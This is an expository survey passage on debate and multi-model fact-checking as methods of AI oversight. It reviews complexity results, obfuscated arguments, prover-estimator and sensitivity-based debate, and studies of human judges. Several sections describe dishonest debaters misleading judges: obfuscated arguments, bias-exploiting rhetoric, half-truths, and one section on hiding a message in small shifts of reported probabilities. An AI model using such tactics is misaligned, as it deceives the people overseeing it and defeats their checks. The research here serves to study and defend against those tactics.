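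2. The moderator's verdict was wrong on 936 of them. For those, GPT-4o received the right verdict and wrote a justification for it from the arguments in the debate.
3. The team trained the moderator on all the debates, with the right verdicts and the original or corrected justifications.

Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 72.8%, and the two false positive rates fell to 0.4% and 1.1%. Training only on the corrected mistakes gave 70.8% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for training only on debates that the moderator had already judged correctly.

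Most of that improvement came from training. A single Llama model trained on the same collection of claims scored 70.2% by reading the evidence directly, so the debate added 2.6 points. Training also taught the moderator how often to give a neutral verdict on this kind of claim. Neutral labels are rare in AVeriTeC (13 of the 100 claims in the sample used to test the four rules), so a model trained on it learns to avoid neutral verdicts. That habit could be a fault where wrong verdicts do more harm, and nobody has tested the trained moderator with penalties like L = 4.

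### What another search buys

An abstention can also mean that the system needs more evidence, and fetching it requires model calls. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared one search with three more elaborate procedures. An *adaptive gate* asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and searches again if it isn't. A *question ledger* plans up to three questions and follows up on unanswered ones. A *tool agent* chooses its own searches and which passages to read.

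With the small stores of selected passages, a single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other procedures used two to seven times as many calls and gained nothing. The team then repeated the test with about 21 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, archived web pages.

| Procedure | Model calls per claim | Right on FEVER | Right on FEVER 2.0 | Right on AVeriTeC |
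| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One search | 1.0 to 1.1 | 62% | 57% | 36% |
| Adaptive gate | 2.3 to 2.7 | 65% | 56% | 34% |
| Question ledger | about 4.6 | 63% | 57% | 37% |
| Tool agent | 7.7 to 10.9 | 66% | 52% | 42% |

Rerunning the single search with the same settings changed its scores by two to five points, so most of the differences in the table could be noise. In a later run that reduced this variation, the adaptive gate gained one to four points but made more than twice as many calls. The agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC is the best sign that a longer search might help, but its uncertainty range includes zero. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search scored 55.7%, although the agent made almost nine times as many calls.

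It helps to find out where the errors come from before adopting any of this. With the small stores, the judge already had all the evidence in 56 of the 62 errors on claims with evidence, so no search could have fixed them. With the full collections, that was true of only 20 of 90 errors. In another 28, the evidence was in the collection but the search missed it, so a better search could help. In another 37, all from AVeriTeC, the collection lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited.

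Search also makes multi-model procedures use many more tokens and take much longer. When the Tribunal could search archived pages, it used about 100,000 tokens and took seven to eight minutes per claim, compared with about 17,000 tokens and two minutes on fixed packets.

### What running the code buys

Running a paper's code gives evidence that rereading the paper cannot. One of the papers examined by Yue and colleagues claimed that written instructions control how a program draws 3D city scenes. FactReview ran the program on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district". The drawing software received identical descriptions both times, so FactReview marked the claim as questioned. A single model call that extracted and assessed the claims without running anything had labelled it supported.

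Most attempts to get this kind of evidence fail. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code available. FactReview could set up 19 of these, completed at least one experiment for 14, and got usable evidence for eight. A completed run counts only if it matches the claim's data, measure and model. FactReview may repair a failed run up to three times by correcting software versions or file paths, without changing the experiment. Without repairs, 24 of 56 planned experiments gave usable evidence. The three rounds of repairs added seven, four and one, so a fourth would probably add little.

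Model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average, of which $1.17 went to the literature search, the largest share. For the 14 papers with a completed experiment, the total averaged $14.40, including $10.30 for computing time. On the 28 papers with code, execution raised the share of sound claims passed from 76.8% to 80.0% and cut false support from 8.0% to 6.5%. About 22 more sound claims and eight fewer unsound ones passed, for at least $144 of computing, or roughly $5 per corrected decision. Execution improved both figures because it added evidence. A tighter gate could not have done so, because it reduces false support but also passes fewer sound claims.

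People's time is often the larger cost. In a study with 36 papers, student reviewers took 96 minutes to review a paper unaided and found 5.6 of the known problems. With a FactReview report they took 25 minutes and found 9.4, and with a Codex report they took 34 minutes and found 7.1. At $3.20 a paper, the FactReview report pays for itself by saving 71 minutes if a reviewer's time is worth more than about $3 an hour. These times exclude the wait for the report, but reviewers can do other work while they wait. The study had only ten participants, and the list of known problems was built starting from claims that FactReview's software extracted, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

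### When a simple vote is the better purchase

If the judge already has the evidence, the simplest way to use more compute is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. On the 300 fixed packets, a vote of five helped about as much as Tribunal replacement, and voting needs no auditor, quotation check or rule about dates.

A majority vote can remove only the errors that vary from one reading to the next. The 9B judge was right 62% of the time. If five readings had erred independently, at least 72% of the majority verdicts would have been right, but only 65% were. All five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims, so the vote could not correct any mistakes on those claims.

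In the earlier comparison with archived web pages, a vote over eight verdicts was right on 48 of 100 claims, while a single verdict was right on 50. The vote used eight times as many calls. In the DebateCV tests on AVeriTeC claims, a vote among three copies of GPT-4o scored 0.6 points higher than one copy. Before adding a vote, a designer can ask the judge the same questions twice, with the passages in a different order the second time. If the verdicts hardly change, more readings will be wasted.

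A system can also use a vote to decide when to abstain. When Shu's seven models split four to three on a program, the majority was right only 65% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.7 it would make sense to refer those programs and accept the rest. But the person who receives the case can't tell from a split vote what to check, whereas a rejected finding comes with a quotation and a reason for the rejection.

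## Can a judge settle a long argument by checking one step?

Voting, searching again and running code all improve accuracy by adding work. Theorists of debate have instead asked how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. They noticed that long arguments are usually long because they branch. Two opponents can follow one branch to a claim small enough for the judge to check.

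### Eight invoices

Suppose a proposer claims that eight invoices add up to $1,900. The right total is $1,800, but the proposer has counted invoice 7 as $400 when it is for $300. The judge has no time to go through all eight. In each round, the proposer splits the disputed invoices in half and gives a total for each half, and the opponent names the half whose total is wrong.

| Round | Proposer's split | Half the opponent names |
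| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Invoices 1–4: $800; invoices 5–8: $1,100 | Invoices 5–8 |
| 2 | Invoices 5–6: $570; invoices 7–8: $530 | Invoices 7–8 |
| 3 | Invoice 7: $400; invoice 8: $130 | Invoice 7 |

The judge reads invoice 7, finds $300, and rules against the proposer. Besides that, the judge only has to check that each pair of halves adds up to the sum in dispute. Because they must add up, a false total always leaves at least one false half, so the proposer can move the error but can't remove it. If the total were right, an honest proposer would give true halves every time, and the last invoice would match the proposer's figure whichever halves the opponent picked. Doubling the number of invoices adds only one round, so a million invoices would take 20 rounds.

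Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, where the judge ends by testing whether a single number is prime. They also prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. ("Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Without an opponent, a judge who checks a proposer's answer directly can settle only the problems in NP, whose solutions come with a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

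The halving procedure needs an opponent who knows which half is false, so the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The procedure also needs evidence that nobody can fake, since a forged invoice 7 would make the last check useless.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. They could choose the pixels but not misreport them. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59% of the time. When the debaters chose the six, the honest one won 74% of games in which any wrong digit counted as a win for its opponent. It won 89% when the dishonest one had to name its digit in advance. The 74% is the fairer comparison with 59%, because the judge still had ten digits to choose from in those games.

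Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters point only to bright pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had ink. As with the clinical notes, the debaters had no way to show that something was missing.

### Counting the bits

The invoice judge read one invoice, but also had to follow the splits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts both. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be certain of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

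Their method replaces halving with pointing. The proposer writes down the result of every elementary operation in the calculation, and the opponent points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are s operations, the judge needs log₂ s bits to read where the opponent is pointing. Three more bits give the result of that operation and its two inputs, so

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

A calculation with 1,024 operations needs 13 bits, and one with about a million needs 23. The main theorem is

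PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where n is the length of the input. The left side is PSPACE with a small allowance, a fixed crib sheet for each input length. In words, the problems that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge are exactly those that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. The proof applies the pointing method to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, the proposer writes out every operation that a judge reading the whole debate would have performed, and the opponent points to a wrong one.

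Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however hard the problem. That is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit, but the theorem allows a multiple of it. If a judge reading the whole debate would need n³ operations, the formula still gives only 63 bits. These figures assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit.

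### An honest side with limited time

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop the assumption that the honest debater can compute without limit. They also allow steps that need human judgement, which they model as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question. For a task of T steps, the honest debater does work proportional to T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large T is.

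In this design, the proposer writes out every step. For the invoices, it lists all eight with a running total. The opponent can check each line, which takes about as much work as adding up the invoices, so it doesn't have to guess where the error is.

People disagree, so a second version of the design lets the oracle's answers vary. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study as badly flawed and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If the opponent objects, the judge asks human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

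This works only if small shifts in human judgement cannot build up into a different conclusion. Formally, the task must be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question put to people, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the method no longer reduces that number once K is about the square root of the number of steps.

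The number of judgements can be fixed and still be very large. The published protocol has the judge draw 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150 times K. Even with K equal to 1, that is about 20 million ratings of one disputed step. A tighter proof might lower the figure, but the protocol has to measure opinion to within about one part in 600, which no ordinary panel of raters could do. The team also proved a version of this theorem in Lean, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real raters behave like the oracle.

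*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and studies when a single proposer can convince a judge with this little checking. This works when the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or when those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. A total of eight invoices doesn't meet the first condition, because one wrong invoice changes the total.

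### An error that neither side can find

Writing everything out takes a lot of work, and some arguments are too long for it. Halving avoids that work, but Barnes and Christiano reported a weakness in it in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people about physics problems.

They had already blocked several ways to cheat. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning suited the part under discussion. Their rules therefore let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part the debate has moved to. They could not block the *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

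The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to code-breakers. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but when Barnes and Christiano wrote, nobody had found its factors. A dishonest proposer says that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above X. One part must be false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to know which.

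The same thing happens with the invoices if the opponent knows from a bank statement that the total is wrong but has no time to add up either half. It has to guess which half contains the false invoice in each of the three rounds, so it finds that invoice one time in eight. With a million invoices, it would succeed about once in a million debates.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It asserts the claim, argues that its answer follows, and repeats. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which ones and so cannot reveal them.

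A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest physics arguments each had about 30 parts even when less than half of the argument had been laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single part to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right. At 96% per step, the chance falls to 29%.

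Barnes and Christiano could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied, but they did not report how often the arguments misled judges. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the judge to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### Giving odds instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use the idea of robustness. They first published the design in June 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The opponent becomes an *estimator*, which no longer has to find the false part. The debate works like this:

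1. The proposer splits its claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each part is true, along with how the parts depend on each other.
3. The proposer picks a part and bets that the estimate for it is too low or too high.
4. The debate continues with that part, until the judge checks one small claim at the end.

The proposer's payoff from the last bet is

direction × (truth − estimate),

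where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the truth is 1 or 0. In earlier rounds, the estimator's later estimates stand in for the truth, so the proposer can also profit from inconsistent estimates.

Suppose the estimator knows that exactly one of the eight invoices is wrong but not which one. It assigns a probability of 0 to the total being right and 7/8 to each invoice being right. A proposer that also doesn't know which invoice is wrong might bet that invoice 3 is more than 7/8 likely to be right. It gains 1/8 if the invoice is right, which has probability 7/8, and loses 7/8 if the invoice is wrong, which has probability 1/8. The expected gain is 7/64 − 7/64 = 0, so on average the proposer gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

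But a dishonest estimator can do the same thing to an honest proposer. If all eight invoices are right, its estimate for the total is off by the maximum of 1, while its estimate for each invoice is off by only 1/8. The proposer's reward for exposing the lie shrinks accordingly, and over several rounds it can become too small to train on.

This is why the *stability* condition is needed. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. The invoice total has ρ = 8. An argument that a drug works because two thirds of studies support it has ρ = 4, since a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. In a code review, a proposer would need enough overlapping tests that doubts about any one of them would hardly affect the conclusion.

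With a depth of d rounds, an honest proposer with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A dishonest proposer does worse on average, even if its argument is unstable. Instability can therefore make a true argument lose but cannot help a false one win, so the design risks false rejects to avoid false accepts.

The theorem has three practical limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's extra work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in a split. That factor is 64 for two parts but about 17 million for eight, so each split must have few parts. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by building one, but nobody can run the procedure it uses because it needs the right answers. Training would have to find such an estimator in some other way.

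### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves much the same with a simpler rule. The proposer splits its claim into parts and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, and the debate continues on that part.

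The opponent gives each part of the argument a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Subject to that rule, the opponent makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this smallest sum, ρ, is the argument's sensitivity. The opponent then picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, this finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. The opponent needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which parts are true.

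| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds an error | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All eight invoices are as listed | 1 | 12.5% | 8 |

Only the first argument meets the limit of ρ = 5. Splitting the invoices in half each round would lower ρ to 2 per round, but over three rounds that multiplies to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 again. For a sum in which every item matters, the guarantee is no better than the one from reading a single invoice at random.

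The method works well on robust arguments with several layers. Over d rounds, the opponent catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 parts per layer, three layers and ρ = 4, that probability is 1/64. Running the debate 293 times would catch a false claim with 99% probability and would take 293 human checks, while the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom layer.

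Li and colleagues strengthen the earlier guarantee in two ways. Their guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the particular proposer it faces. Li and colleagues also prove that any large improvement on their result would have to use some knowledge of how people judge. If people's judgement is treated as a black box, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 human checks in an example like this one, when no available argument has a lower ρ.

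### A correct verdict with a message inside it

All these guarantees concern the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has several ways to win and can choose between them for its own reasons. In their example, a proposer in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe can prove that it is by picking evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, although nobody asked the judge to consider the cause.

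They measure this effect in the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary. The proposer reports a probability at each step, and it can shift every report up or down by a small amount Δ to signal one of two hidden messages. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), with d = 150K as before, this hardly affects the verdict. The leaked information grows in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the message can be read from the judge's record.

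With K equal to 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so leaking a single yes-or-no message would be very slow, taking on the order of six million steps. But a real debater chooses probabilities and also words and examples, which the formal model doesn't cover.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object when a proposer's reports have drifted in one direction over many steps, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. A proposer that makes large enough shifts then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least 60%. The judge has to check every step in the disputed stretch, so the remedy loses some of the efficiency that made the protocol attractive.

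### What the last step demands

Each result relies on an honest opponent with a particular ability and on a judge who can settle the final claim.

| Result | What the honest opponent must do | What the last check assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halving (2018) | Know which half is false | The judge makes no mistakes |
| Query complexity | Find a faulty operation in the full calculation | The judge reads a few bits without error |
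| Doubly-efficient debate | Check every written step | People may disagree, but their typical answer counts as the truth |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give odds that the proposer can't beat | The human answer counts as the truth |
| Sensitive debate | Calculate how fragile the argument is | The human answer counts as the truth |

Current systems meet the last assumption when a program can settle the final claim, for example by running `average([])` to see whether it produces an error or by comparing an invoice with a stated amount. They meet it much less reliably when a model has to interpret something. In one of the code debates described earlier, the judge got the answer wrong even though the critic had narrowed the dispute to a single failing input. The Tribunal's auditor likewise misread a single quotation in the prank-website case.

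People may also struggle to check a single step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that ends in one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge may be able to follow the logic without knowing the terms, but the researchers were unsure whether a debater could hide a flaw there. They also worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. One suggestion was to reward a debater that admits a question is too hard and can defend that admission, which would give debate its own form of abstention.

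Small error rates matter a great deal when the protocol repeats the check. Suppose the judge is wrong 1% of the time, independently, in the 293 runs above. An honest proposer would then have about a 95% chance of losing at least one run, so a single loss would no longer prove that the claim was false. The judge would have to compare the rate of losses with the rate its own mistakes would produce, which takes many more runs. Repetition doesn't help if people make the same mistake every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic errors as an open problem.

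Designs that require an opponent to find the faulty step cannot work when the opponent misses it, and even two companies' models together missed many of the planted errors in Song's experiment. Sampling doesn't require an opponent to find the fault, but it only works for arguments that still hold despite some errors.

For arguments that a judge can't settle by checking one step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining two methods. The proposer would have to prove its mathematical claims in Lean, where a long chain of fragile steps is acceptable because the computer checks every step. Prover-estimator debate would handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The researchers have not built this combination, and it would not cover arguments that are fragile and also depend on human judgement, such as an interpretation of a contract that would change if one clause were misread.

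## Can a judge be misled with true evidence?

The theorems about debate treat the judge's answer to the last small claim as the truth, and designs such as the Tribunal try to ensure that everything behind a verdict is genuine. Neither stops a speaker from misleading the judge with true statements. Suppose reviewer B runs `average` on 51 lists, and it crashes on the one empty list and gives the right answer on the other 50. If B reports only the 50 right answers, anyone who repeats those runs will confirm the report, but it leaves out the crash. If B reports instead that the function passed 98% of its tests, the figure includes the crash but makes it look minor. A judge that checks only whether evidence is true would accept both reports.

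### The same facts, told differently

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four short detective stories with known solutions to measure the effect of presentation alone. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed. Each side spoke three times, first to present facts that suited its case, then to make its accusation, and finally to reply to its opponent. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently, but they were instructed not to invent facts or bring in any from outside the story.

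The researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones for each story. To alter a debate, they regenerated one side's accusation and reply in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The four weaknesses were giving too much weight to early information, mistaking length for quality, overlooking faulty reasoning, and mistaking technical language for expertise. Then 369 people who had not read the story each read one of the 68 debates and named the culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right.

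Altering one side's speeches shifted readers' choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). In a debate that would otherwise split its readers evenly, the altered side would win about 59% of them. Half of the alterations helped the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the shift came from style rather than from being right. The estimated shifts for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was reliably above zero by itself because only a fraction of the readers saw each one.

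Ordinary rhetoric would probably sway judges less. Before showing an altered debate to people, Liu and colleagues tried it on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. They regenerated the debates that failed until they passed. The result therefore describes speeches selected for their power to move a judge, which training against a judge would also select for. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so it could not answer the altered ones. When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, their model judge became more accurate. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues gave only one side the advantage.

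Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Readers named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall accuracy was close to chance. But each story used only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may simply have been easier to solve.

Only 30% of the people who read an altered debate could say afterwards which side it favoured. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 people who explained their choice, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Better readers may both notice more and concentrate on physical evidence, so neither comparison shows that a warning or a checklist would help.

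One defence is to give the decision to an auditor that never reads the speeches, as the Tribunal does. The four alterations worked through style and argument, so most of their effect should disappear if the auditor sees only quotations, although nobody has tried this on the detective debates. The auditor would still depend on which facts the debaters chose to quote. In one of the stories, a school's star quarterback disappears because his mother has locked him in at home to keep him from playing. She says that she found his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the narrator has seen it in his locker at school. An auditor that receives only her statement can confirm that she made it, but has no reason to suspect her.

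### Half-truths

A *half-truth* is a claim that states only correct facts but misleads by leaving others out. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung) made detecting half-truths a separate task and built a collection of about 15,000 political claims for it. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician who claims to have reduced the national debt by 15% but omits that it rose by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 that rises to 120 and then falls by 15% ends at 102, higher than it started. The politician's 15% figure would still pass a check against the records.

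Any short account leaves things out, so an omission does not prove bad faith. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news articles into eight types, including missing background, missing comparisons and played-down severity. One type, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news. A judge therefore has to decide whether an omission changes the conclusion, and string matching cannot help with that.

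The obvious defence is to have an opponent supply what the speaker left out. In Tang and colleagues' RADAR system, a "politician" makes the best case for the claim from 20 retrieved passages. A "scientist" looks through the same passages for missing context and selective framing, and a judge then answers "true", "half-true" or "false". The table compares RADAR with two other systems on the same claims, with all three using a small Qwen model. FIRE is a single model that alternates between searching and checking, and D2D is a debate with fixed sides for and against.

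| System | Half-truths passed as true, of 406 | True claims recognised as true, of 93 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FIRE | 155 | 73 |
| D2D | 71 | 33 |
| RADAR | 45 | 53 |

RADAR beat the other debate system on both measures. Compared with FIRE, it let through 110 fewer half-truths but recognised 20 fewer true claims. It labelled 31 of the 93 true claims "half-true", and only 48% of all the claims it gave that label were half-true. Tang and colleagues attribute some of this to the scientist raising minor counterpoints that tip the verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that had the same tendency more strongly. An opponent rewarded for finding omissions will always find one, and rewarding it only for omissions that matter requires a judge who can tell which ones do.

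An opponent can't supply a fact it doesn't have. Both of RADAR's debaters see the same retrieved passages. On a sample of 150 claims, accuracy fell from 70% with 20 passages to 47% with one. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, giving the system all the relevant evidence instead of search results raised accuracy on the full test from 78% to 84%.

Even when the opponent supplies the missing fact, the judge may not use it. One claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did, but in 2012, and the claim suggests he was responding to the war that began in 2022. When an advocate and a critic debated the claim, the critic pointed out that the sale came before the war and that linking the two was misleading. The judge still ruled the claim true because it was factually accurate. When the debaters were instead a politician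 and a scientist, who made much the same points, the judge ruled it half-true. One example can't show that the roles made the difference, but the politician and scientist did better overall, perhaps because the scientist's instructions ask for missing context rather than for opposition.

### Asking what is missing

Judges also miss omissions even when they have the whole source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) started with accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each. In 293 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. A model read the transcript and scored each note. Across eight judge setups, the flawed copy got the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with an omission, where guessing would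 give 50%.

Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge looking for omissions has no passage to examine, because nothing in the note marks where a fact is missing. Rewording the question, polling the judge eight times and having a program optimise the prompt all changed how many notes judges flagged, but did not make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

It helped to have one model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another check whether each fact appears in the note. The second model then checks for specific facts instead of judging whether anything is missing, and the note's framing can't influence the list. This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told one model to do both steps flagged more of the notes with an omission (36.9%) but also wrongly flagged more of the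 complete ones (6.2%).

Both methods therefore missed more than 60% of the omissions, and both did badly when the note still mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere. They also need the full source, which the judges in the debates about stories did not have. A fact-checker using the open web has no complete list of relevant facts to check against.

### When the evidence points both ways

A half-truth leaves something out of the claim. A judge can also have all the evidence, see that it points in two directions, and report only one of them. Xu gives the example of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was one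 of the permitted answers. Another search could not have helped, because the panel already had all the evidence.

Four newer models picked a side on 21% to 48% of such claims even though the prompt forbade it. With a plain prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, they did so on 59% to 64%. The strict wording therefore helps, but part of the gain came from the models using the "conflicting" label more freely. When the evidence all pointed one way, the strict wording raised the share of claims they wrongly labelled "conflicting" by 2 to 15 percentage points.

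A rule can even force the verdict. Xu compared a majority vote of the three-model panel with a rule that returns "conflicting" whenever any one of the models returns that verdict.

| | Majority vote | "Conflicting" if any model says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting claims given a one-sided verdict, of 150 | 28 | 15 |
| Conflicting claims labelled "conflicting", of 150 | 116 | 134 |
| One-sided claims judged correctly, of 100 | 78 | 67 |

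The rule gained 18 correct labels and lost 11, a net gain only because conflicting claims make up more than half of this sample. Of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set, 38 are labelled conflicting and 427 supported or refuted. If the rates in the table held there, the rule would gain about five correct verdicts and lose about 47. The rule is worth using where mixed questions are common, or where a one-sided verdict on one does far more harm than an unnecessary "conflicting".

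The rule also can't weigh evidence. The passage about lung disease is enough to turn "refuted" into "conflicting", whether or not the person asking has a lung disease. A side with a losing case could block a verdict with one true passage in its favor, however minor. Xu also tested a veto in which a model splits the claim into parts and blocks a one-sided verdict if the evidence on any part is mixed. It caught 13 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but it also flagged 21 of the 100 claims whose evidence was one-sided.

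People find the distinction hard too. Two reviewers applied the same written rules to 20 claims to decide which should keep the label "conflicting". One chose three and the other chose two, with no claims in common. All these error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, so some of the "wrong" one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable.

### Writing the evidence out again

If the problem is how evidence is presented to the judge, restating it neutrally first might help. The closest test of this is a second experiment by Xu. Each model listed the evidence for and against a claim, without being asked for a verdict. In a new conversation, it then received the claim, the original evidence and its own list, and gave its verdict.

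One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell by 8 to 11 percentage points for three of the four models and did not clearly change for the fourth. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer of these verdicts, with no increase in false "conflicting" labels. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer but also 11 more false "conflicting" labels, so much of its improvement came from using the label more often.

A judge can list evidence on both sides and then give a one-sided verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against its verdict. Computing the verdict from the list by rule would prevent this, but then every minor item would count, as it does under the rule that lets one model force a "conflicting" verdict.

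In this experiment, the same model wrote the list and gave the verdict, working from a short, fixed set of evidence. In a debate, a neutral party would have to write the restatement and would face the same choice as the debaters about what to include. If it worked only from the speeches, it could remove the jargon and padding from the quarterback debate but would not learn about the lunch in the locker unless a debater had mentioned it. A restatement written from the full source avoids this problem, but it requires a model that can read the whole source and pick out what matters, which is much of what the debate was supposed to accomplish.

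### The person who reads the verdict

The person who receives a verdict usually has not followed the process, and often gets an explanation with it. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect readers. Their system, ED2D, adds a Wikipedia search to the D2D debate, and its explanation contains the debate transcript and the retrieved evidence. They used claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, whose editors had already written an article about each.

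Of the 200 participants, 100 saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly and 100 saw claims that it had judged wrongly. Within each group, a quarter saw only the claims, a quarter saw ED2D's verdict and explanation, a quarter saw the Snopes article, and a quarter saw both. Each person rated 20 claims as true or false. The researchers warned them that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how often participants were right.

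| What participants saw | ED2D right, false claims | ED2D right, true claims | ED2D wrong, false claims | ED2D wrong, true claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 64% | 67% | 60% | 69% |
| ED2D's explanation | 80% | 81% | 42% | 52% |
| The Snopes article | 86% | 89% | 81% | 83% |
| Both | 88% | 92% | 68% | 76% |

A right verdict raised readers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about 17. At those rates, a system improves accuracy overall if it is right on more than about 53% of claims. ED2D was right on 78% of the 448 Snopes claims, so it would raise readers' accuracy by about eight points on average. But people trusted it as much when it was wrong as when it was right. After reading a wrong explanation of a false claim, they believed the claim more and were more willing to share it.

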